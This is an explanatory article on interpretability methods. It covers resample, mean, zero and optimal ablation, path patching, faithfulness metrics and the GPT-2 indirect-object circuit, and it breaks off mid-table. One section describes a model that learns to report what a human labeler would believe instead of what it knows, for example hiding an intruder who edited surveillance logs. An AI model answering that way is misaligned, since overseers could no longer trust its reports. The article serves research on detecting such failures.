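# Resampling unrelated computation to test whether a model's correct behavior rests on the intended mechanism

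## What does it mean for a correct answer to rest on the intended mechanism?

Researchers run resampling tests on trained neural networks because a correct answer does not show how the network arrived at it. The experimenter picks the parts of the network's computation that should not affect the answer, replaces their values with ones the same parts took on other inputs, and checks whether the network still answers correctly.

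A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the desired ones on a collection of examples, the training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the computation it produces. Developers still usually have in mind a computation that they want the network to use for a task, and this is called the intended mechanism. A shortcut is a computation that gives correct outputs only because of a correlation in the training data.

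### Many functions fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Half of the million training strings nested properly, like (()()), and were labeled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were labeled false. A network could therefore label every training string correctly by checking the nesting, or just by comparing the two counts.

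All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings such as ))((, which have equal counts but do not nest, so the nesting and counting rules disagree on them. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, another mostly rejected them, and a small third cluster judged them by the first symbol alone. The first-symbol rule mislabels half of the false strings in the training data, so the third cluster cannot have been using it there and used it only on unfamiliar strings. Among networks two or three layers deep, the training settings and random seed determined whether a network followed the nesting rule or the counting rule.

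Accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer keeps out of training, cannot distinguish such networks, because the candidate rules give the same answers on that data too. Statisticians call this abundance of equally good fits the Rashomon effect. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites 2022 work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that one training pipeline can produce predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests. They concluded that stress tests should determine which predictor to trust. Explanations of a network have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls methods that study only inputs and outputs "fundamentally limited", because several explanations can fit the same behavior equally well.

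Even if training favors simple functions, it may not produce the intended one, because the intended function is not always the simplest that fits the training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example. Every positive training example is a ring of nodes with two marked nodes exactly opposite each other, and every negative example is a pair of separate rings with one marked node in each. Checking whether the marked nodes are connected classifies all of these correctly and is simpler than any rule about opposite positions. The two kinds of rule give different answers when the marked nodes are side by side on one ring.

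Image models have long relied on shortcuts. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes classifiers that failed to recognize a cow on a beach because there was no grass, and early question-answering models that answered "yes" to most yes/no questions. Sharkey and colleagues mention networks that recognized fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

Much stronger models can also give right answers without the evidence the question is about. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models from 2025 questions about images without providing the images. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, though this figure is not corrected for lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On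 held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with, and it outperformed human radiologists by more than 10% on average. These results show that a model can reach the right answer without the image, but not whether it ignores the image when it has one.

A computation can also be unexpected without being a shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, where a person might use simple carries. Nobody planned that method, but it is a valid way to add and doesn't depend on an accident of the training data. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted, so a test for the intended mechanism has to start from some statement of what they intended.

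### Honest answers and predicted answers

Stress tests work when someone can find inputs on which the candidate functions differ and can identify the right output. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where this may be impossible. A developer trains a model to do some task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. People label the questions they can answer reliably, and the model learns question-answering from those labels.

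Two policies fit such labels. The intended policy honestly reports the model's own picture of the world in words. The instrumental policy predicts what a human labeler would say. (Later work on the problem of getting a model to report what it knows calls them the direct translator and the human simulator.) They agree wherever the labeler is right. Suppose an intruder enters a data center and edits the surveillance logs, and the model's internal picture includes both events. The model reports the intruder under the intended policy, but under the instrumental policy it answers that nobody came in, because a person looking at the logs would think so. The developer cannot fix this by adding the case to the training data, because the labeler does not know the correct label.

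Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, labelers make predictable mistakes, and a model that reproduces them fits the labels better than one that answers correctly. Second, a model that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that computation, whereas honest translation requires rules connecting the model's internal concepts to human language. For illustration, Christiano supposed that specifying the instrumental policy takes 1,000 bits and specifying the intended one takes 10,000. A follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, describes a variant that does not depend on the model needing to predict people. The simplest translation might be to generate the observations the model predicts, such as a video, and then infer what state of affairs, in human terms, could have produced them. This gives wrong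 answers whenever the video is misleading.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this contrast in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the labels do not determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that does best by the training objective under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable models may still produce one.

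That second result shows only that the bad outcome may occur, with no estimate of how often. It also concerns training that depends only on behavior. Friedl and colleagues don't rule out methods that examine the model's internals, and they suggest feedback from interpretability tools as future work.

### Activations, graphs, circuits and interventions

Researchers studying the inside of a network represent it as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges pass them to other nodes. An activation is the value that one part of the network has for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the graph stays the same. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the possible choices of node, from a single neuron to an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) to the output of a whole layer. A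 circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that someone claims is responsible for a behavior.

An intervention sets a node to a value of the experimenter's choosing and lets the rest of the network run on from there. Write *x* for the input, *z* for the node, *z*₁ for the activation it would naturally have, *z*₂ for the substitute, and *m* for some measurement of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. Mueller and colleagues define the effect of the intervention as

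IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)),

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced on the node. An effect of zero means that this substitution, on this input, made no difference to this measurement. The substitute can be zero, an average over many inputs or, in resample ablation, the activation that the node takes on another, randomly drawn input.

When a model refuses a request, Mueller and colleagues ask whether it did so because the request was toxic or because the request mentioned a demographic group that often comes up in toxic requests. The refusal looks the same either way. If an experimenter can find the activations that carry the mention of the group, replacing only those activations will show whether the refusal depends on them.

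Observing a network without intervening on it can mislead us about which parts carry out the intended mechanism. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found attention heads whose activity tracked the nesting of the string, and the presence of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But when they disabled the heads, they found that some types had been working against the rule.

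### Local reasons

Christiano proposed distinguishing the two question-answering policies by asking why each policy's answers are consistent with one another. A relationship holds for local reasons if a small, specified part of the computation is enough to make it hold, whatever values the rest of the computation takes.

For example, a dog tends to cause a barking sound. Under the intended policy, the model answers "is there a dog?" and "is there barking?" from its own representations of the dog and the noise. Confirming that the two answers are related as they should be requires only the link from dog to noise and the translation of each into words. The relationship would hold even if everything else in the graph had unrelated values. Under the instrumental policy, the model works out what the recording would contain and then what a labeler would conclude from it. The two answers now depend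 on the recording, and they are related correctly only for the kind of recordings the world really produces. Confirming this requires following the whole path from the dog through the recording to the labeler. This extra work suggested to Christiano that the amount of work needed for checking might itself be informative.

Christiano pointed out that the contrast is not always so clear. A labeler convinced that dogs bark may report a dog and barking together no matter what the recording contains. Christiano argued that some other relationship that people expect will then depend on the recording, because the labeler's beliefs imply predictions about recordings, and an arbitrary recording will violate some of them.

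### An example with three inputs

Let *a* and *b* be two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the correct label be *a* AND *b*, which is 1 only when both are 1. Two models receive *a*, *b* and a third input, *c*, which always equals the label in the training data. The AND model computes *a* AND *b* and ignores *c*, while the copying model outputs *c* and ignores the coins. Both score 100% in training and on any held-out data from the same source.

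They are not the only candidates. Three binary inputs have eight possible combinations, but only four occur in training, because the coins can land in four ways and each outcome determines *c*. A function can give either output on each of the other four combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data perfectly.

If we replace *c* with its value from another input, drawn independently at random, the AND model stays at 100%. The copying model is right only when the new *c* matches the label. The new *c* and the label are each 1 with probability 1/4, so both are 1 with probability 1/16 and both are 0 with probability 9/16, and accuracy falls to 10/16, or 62.5%. The relationship between output and coins depends only on the two coins and one AND operation in the AND model, but in the copying model it also depends on how somebody assembled the data.

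A model that outputs 1 when *a* AND *b* is 1 or when *c* is 1 also fits the training data. It errs when the label is 0 and the borrowed *c* is 1. This happens with probability 3/16, so the model scores 81.25%. Of the 16 functions, only the AND function still scores 100%, because independent draws of *c* eventually produce all eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*.

The size of the drop in accuracy can be misleading. If the label is 1 with probability *p*, a model that copies an unrelated *c* is still right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For an event that occurs once in a hundred cases, this is 98.02%, so accuracy would barely drop even if the model relied entirely on the shortcut.

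Running such a test requires deciding which parts of the computation to treat as irrelevant and where the replacement values come from. The accuracies below, always measured against the original label, show how much the results depend on both decisions.

| What the experimenter replaces | AND model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| *c*, from an independent random input | 100% | 62.5% |
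| *c*, from a fair coin | 100% | 50% |
| *c*, from another input with the same label | 100% | 100% |
| *a* and *b* together, from an independent random input | 62.5% | 100% |

Declaring the coins irrelevant instead of *c* would reverse the verdict. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either model, and the AND model counts as correct only because the designers said that the answer should come from the coins. In this example, they can specify that by naming an input. In a real network, a shortcut seldom has its own input (the grass a model uses to recognize a cow is in the same photograph as the cow), so the designers have to declare internal activations irrelevant instead, and that declaration is a hypothesis about what information those activations carry.

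The resampling distribution is the set of inputs from which replacements are drawn, with their probabilities. Drawing *c* only from inputs with the same label preserves the correlation that the copying model exploits, so only the four training combinations appear and all 16 functions pass. If the replacements come from a source far from anything in training, the network may behave differently simply because its situation is unfamiliar. Asadi and colleagues found something similar with whole images. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the same question as though the image were there.

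## How is part of a network's computation resampled, and how much does the replacement matter?

To carry out resample ablation on a node *z*, with *z*(*x*) for its activation on input *x* and *m* again for a measurement of the output, an experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on *x* and record *m*.
2. Draw another input *x*′ at random from the resampling distribution, run the network on it and save *z*(*x*′).
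3. Run the network on *x* again, but overwrite the node's activation with *z*(*x*′).
4. Recompute everything that comes after the node and record *m* again.
5. Repeat for many draws of *x*′ and average the change.

With E for the average over those draws, the result is

effect = E[ *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*(*x*′))) ].

Researchers usually also average over many inputs *x*. Increases and decreases can cancel in this average, so an average effect near zero shows that the node is irrelevant only if the individual changes are small too.

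The choice of *x*′ determines which information the experimenter replaces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, so a changed answer suggests that the patched nodes carry information about the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark.

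A hand-picked partner prompt shares most of its words with *x*, so the borrowed activation still carries some information about *x*. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of *x*, for example when *x*′ is drawn at random, independently of *x*. Many papers call both "resample ablation".

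### Zero, mean and noise ablation

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. Noise ablation either adds random noise, often to the network's input, or replaces the whole activation with a sample from a normal distribution that has the activation's usual mean and variance. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same node.

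Suppose a node is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next step takes its absolute value, so the output is always 1. Resampling sometimes flips the node's sign, but the output stays at 1. The node's mean is 0, a value it never takes, so mean and zero ablation both change the output to 0. Resampling correctly shows that nothing downstream depends on the node's sign, which is the only thing about it that varies. The output does depend on the node's absolute value being 1, as zero ablation correctly shows.

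Suppose a network has to report a signal *s*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. It adds *s* to a node holding a redundant copy, 2*s*, and reports the sign of the sum. If the copy is removed, the sum is *s* and the answer is still right. If the copy is replaced with one from another input, it has the wrong sign half the time, and the answer is then wrong because the copy is larger than *s*.

| What replaces the node | Absolute-value network: output (normally 1) | Redundant-copy network: accuracy |
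|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 100% |
| Value from a random input | 1 | 50% |
| Zero, which is also the mean | 0 | 100% |
| Noise with the same mean and spread | 0.80 on average | 69% |
| The best constant | 1 | 100% |

Resampling does no harm in the first network and the most harm in the second. A drop in performance after resampling therefore shows that the network uses the node's value, but the network may not need the node to get the answer right.

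Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that means and resampled values remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Anything constant across those inputs, such as the grammar of a fixed sentence template, remains.

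*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections to mean ablation: it can put the network into states it doesn't normally enter, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the network may rely on. The paper still uses mean ablation. In its early experiments, circuits scored well much more easily when activations were replaced with values from other inputs, but those circuits were less complete and looked unsatisfying on inspection.

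### Damaging a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

The procedure above damages a run that would otherwise give the right answer, to test whether the replaced activation is necessary to maintain the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, even when the replacement is a real activation and not random noise. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, which differs from the clean one in a way that changes the answer, and copies in activations from the clean run.

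Suppose nodes *A* and *B* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the output is *A* AND *B*, damaging either node (noising) breaks the behavior, but repairing only one (denoising) doesn't restore it, so denoising one node at a time misses both. If the output is *A* OR *B*, repairing either node restores the behavior, but damaging only one has no effect, so noising one node at a time misses both.

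Denoising can also succeed for an uninformative reason. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the clean computation before it. Similarly, restoring a late node that holds the answer would work whether the intended mechanism or a shortcut had produced that answer.

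To test a whole circuit, an experimenter can run the clean prompt and resample everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore everything inside it. The first method lets information about the clean input reach the output only through the circuit. Miller and colleagues note that with the second, the clean signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit. An experimenter who wants to check that the rest of the computation does not matter therefore needs the first method. They also need to replace the rest all at once, because real transformers contain OR arrangements such as backup heads, which take over when other heads fail.

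### How metrics rank circuits differently

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word. KL divergence compares the full model's whole distribution *P* with the altered model's distribution *Q*:

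KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(word) · ln( *P*(word) / *Q*(word) ).

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70, "John" 0.10 and a third word 0.20. Three candidate circuits give the following results.

| | P(Mary), P(John), P(third word) | Logit difference, as a share of the full model's | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 100% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.35, 0.05, 0.60 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.05 |
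| Circuit 2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 64% | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Circuit 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 149% | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Circuit 1 matches the full model's logit difference exactly, although it ranks the third word above "Mary". Circuit 2 has the lowest KL divergence. Circuit 3 has the lowest loss because it does the task better than the full model, but that doesn't make it a better explanation of how the full model works.

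Heimersheim and Nanda generally favor the logit difference for exploration because each node of a transformer adds to the logits roughly independently of the others. Probabilities respond less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can mislead in denoising, though, because the corrupted run favors the wrong answer. A replacement that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and appear to restore the correct behavior.

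### How far faithfulness scores move

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier works on transformers and found that no two were the same. They then retested a well-known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had published in 2022. Wang and colleagues ran clean prompts, replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with their mean activations over prompts containing three unrelated names, and computed

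faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

They obtained 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the details of the test and left the circuit as it was.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for nodes but not for edges) |
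| Replace activations at every word position, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Steadily higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, and the variant closest to this description had a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the test has removed something that works against the right answer.

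The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 89%, while the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. The circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores on individual prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50%, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

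Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than trained. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. An edge in it carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact and zero ablation destroys it, so the edge belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had compared the output of three resampling-based circuit-finding algorithms with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three had appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the resampling circuit, which each recovered perfectly.

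Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to an ablation method. In the IOI case, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation if they take that prediction for granted and want to know how the model selects the name. When testing for an intended mechanism, choosing the ablation method is part of specifying what the designers intended.

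Results also depend on the replacement in newer models and methods. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from a corrupted prompt to find and score circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone would identify backup heads. The ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with noise and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own ranking, which measures a head's effect when other heads are already ablated, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements. Some of the sensitivity to the replacement may therefore come from testing nodes one at a time.

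### Noise against real prompts

The way a prompt is corrupted can also affect the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding strong Gaussian noise to the key words with swapping them for similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean activations in the corrupted run. An influential 2022 study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a band of early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak in those layers with noise, but it was two to five times lower with word swaps. On some arithmetic tasks, however, word swaps gave the sharper peak.

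On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal computation as well as removing information. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, they give that name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a word swap, they attend just as strongly to the name that is now correct, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that influence the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

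The metric affected which heads Zhang and Nanda detected. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One head in the IOI circuit makes the right answer less likely. After a word swap, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. This head lowered it by 0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability, but they detected it with both logit difference and KL divergence. The choice of word to corrupt also mattered. They found all three name movers under almost every method when they corrupted the first two names, but missed most of them when they corrupted the second mention of the giver.

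### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to settle the choice of replacement by asking how well the model could do without the node. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. Deletion removes information that later steps need. Spoofing inserts false information, as resampling does in the redundant-copy network. Only deletion reflects the importance of the node, so Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant *a*\* that does the least damage:

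*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimizes E[ loss( output on *x* with *z* = *a*, normal output on *x* ) ].

No total ablation can do less damage than replacing the value with *a*\*, because the average loss under a random replacement cannot be lower than the loss for the best single replacement value. In practice, Li and Janson search for *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing. They also searched for the best 1,000-edge circuits under each method. The loss with optimal ablation was 88% lower than with resampling, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 32% lower than with activations from a paired prompt.

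The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looked much better under this method. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, automatic searches found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84–85% lower, which would suggest that the careful manual analysis was badly wrong. Li and Janson take this difference as a sign that spoofing distorts the other methods' scores.

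Optimal ablation is a good measure of how much a node's information contributes, but a weak test of whether a behavior holds for local reasons. It shows only that the behavior survives one constant value, which the experimenter chose to preserve it. Resampling covers the range of values the node actually takes, so it can expose a dependence that a well-chosen constant hides.

### Training a decomposition by random ablation

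All of these methods replace the activations of nodes that someone chose beforehand. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead use random ablation to find the parts. They split each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A small auxiliary network estimates for each input how much each subcomponent matters, as a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

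*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*, with *r* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with *g* = 1 is left unchanged, and one with *g* = 0 can be scaled down by any amount. Training penalizes differences between the masked network's output and the original output, differences between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, and high values of *g*. This adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that as few subcomponents as possible are needed on each input.

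Shrinking the pieces by separate random amounts is a stricter test than removing all the expendable ones together. Removing two pieces that cancel each other out together has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so both should count as important under the stricter test.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms. One network compresses 40 input features into 10 dimensions, with a separate column of weights for each feature. The method recovered each column's direction almost exactly (cosine similarity of 1.000) and its length to within about 1%. It also worked on networks that spread a computation over two or three layers. In these cases the researchers knew which subcomponents belonged together, which they would not know in a language model.

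In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model uses 205 on average at each position in a text. Random masking raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had already reached after only 27% of its training computation.

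The 2026 method adds masks that an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible, because random masks can greatly underestimate the worst case. Suppose that half of 10,000 expendable pieces each add 0.001 to some quantity and the other half each subtract 0.001, so that they sum to zero. Removing a random half typically shifts the sum by about 0.05. Removing only the negative pieces shifts it by 5, a hundred times as much.

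The decomposition withstands only a limited attack. After 20 steps of optimizing the masks to attack it, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, so masking some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces changes the output greatly.

Yet Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness. A network may hold many circuits that are idle on a given input and add only faint interference, which an attacker can line up as in the arithmetic above. To prevent this, they make the attacker use the same masks for a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate a decomposition. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, but they tentatively suggest requiring it for the ablations that people would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, on the inputs those people care about.

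## How does path patching test which routes through a network carry the answer?

Resampling a node changes what every later node receives from it, which is often too coarse to test a claim about a particular route. In a transformer, attention heads and MLPs (feedforward layers that process each position in the text separately) add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which all later components read. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect the output directly, through a head in layer 7, or through a longer chain. Path patching replaces the value sent along chosen routes and leaves the other routes unchanged. An experimenter can use it to test whether the layer 3 head matters only because the layer 7 head reads its output, by changing only what the layer 7 head receives from it.

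### Giving each route its own copy

Suppose node *A* feeds the output directly and also feeds node *B*, which feeds the output too. *A* has only one value at a time, so changing it affects both routes. To change one route at a time, the experimenter rewrites the graph so that each node that takes *A* as input has its own copy of *A* and of everything before it. The output is unchanged if all the copies receive the same input, but the experimenter can now run one copy on a different input.

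Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, continue the copying all the way back to the input. Their example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁( *f*₀(*x*) + *x* ) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. In the rewritten graph, each appearance is a separate input:

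*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁( *f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂ ) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

To test whether *f*₁ uses the output of *f*₀, the experimenter replaces only *x*₃.

Every further layer of this kind doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which makes 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, even if each layer counts as a single node. Miller and colleagues left fully rewritten graphs out of their experiments for this reason. To test a single route, though, an experimenter can get the same result by saving activations and reusing them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching in this form. It measures how a sender node affects the output through a receiver node:

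1. Run the network on another input, *x*′, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original input, *x*, and save the activations and the measurement *m*.
3. Run it on *x* again with the sender set to its value from *x*′. Hold the nodes on all other routes at their values from step 2, and save what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run it on *x* once more, changing only what the receiver takes in. Recompute everything after the receiver and record *m*.
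5. Average the change in *m* over many pairs of inputs.

In step 3, Wang and colleagues hold all the other attention heads fixed but recompute the MLPs, so they count a route through an MLP as direct.

In a three-node example, *A* is 1 on the original input and 0 on the other. The table shows the output of three small networks when different routes carry the value from the other input.

| Routes that carry the other value of *A* | Output = 3*A* − *B*, with *B* = 2*A* | Output = *A* OR *B*, with *B* = *A* | Output = *A* AND *B*, with *B* = *A* |
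|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (ordinary resampling) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the direct route | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the route through *B* | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary resampling gives the same result for all three networks, but path patching gives different results. In the first network, the direct route raises the output by 3 and the route through *B* lowers it by 2. Patching either route alone has no effect in the OR network and produces the whole change in the AND network.

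Two routes can also cancel out completely. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. So even if every edge in a chain matters, the first node may make no difference to the last. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, because many routes usually connect any two nodes.

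### Scoring a claim about paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test of any claim that a behavior depends only on certain paths. A hypothesis specifies the graph, the set of important paths, a distribution of input pairs and a measure δ of the difference between two outputs. For each pair, the important paths receive the reference input *x*ᵣ, and all the others receive the same counterfactual input *x*꜀. With *G*ₕ for the output of this patched network, the average unexplained effect is

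AUE = E[ δ( *G*(*x*ᵣ), *G*ₕ(*x*ᵣ, *x*꜀) ) ].

A perfect hypothesis has an AUE of zero. For scale, they divide by the average total effect, which is the error when every path receives the counterfactual input:

ATE = E[ δ( *G*(*x*ᵣ), *G*(*x*꜀) ) ], and proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test a popular account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Nathan" and "N" appears again, for example, the model should predict "athan". According to the account, a head in an early layer records at "athan" that "N" came before it. An induction head in a later layer then uses that record to find "athan" and copy it. The experiment used a transformer with two layers of eight heads each and 100,000 passages of web text. A score of 0% here means that a hypothesis does no better than treating the two induction heads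 as irrelevant.

| Paths treated as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the simple account | 28.2% |
| Also those through first-layer heads that pass on the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Also those needed to match the last three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Also those needed to repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them | 73.5% |

They found the last of these by checking which words the patched model predicted worse than the original model did. Many of those words, such as "Newport", had appeared earlier in the text. The simple account included the right heads but left out most of what they do.

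A high score can be misleading when the model is very confident. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 90%, the patched model gives it 33%, and the model running entirely on the counterfactual input gives it 0.005%. The corresponding losses are 0.1, 1.1 and 9.9. The hypothesis explains about 90% of the effect, even though the patched model would usually get the word wrong.

The score also measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient. If nine identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any five of them reproduce it exactly, and a hypothesis that omits the other four has an AUE of zero.

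### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They generated sentences from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of them, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences. They took the replacement activations from sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

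The analysis worked backward from the output, starting with the direct route from each of the model's 144 heads to the logits. Patching three of these routes sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. The first three routes start at the name movers, so the next step was to find out why those heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John".

A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and then copies a value from the positions that match best. Path patching can target the query, the key or the value separately. Wang and colleagues patched the routes into the queries of the three name movers and found four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". They then patched the routes into the values of those four heads and found heads that detect the repeated name. Patching the routes into the keys of some of those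 heads revealed two more heads. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but make them less likely |
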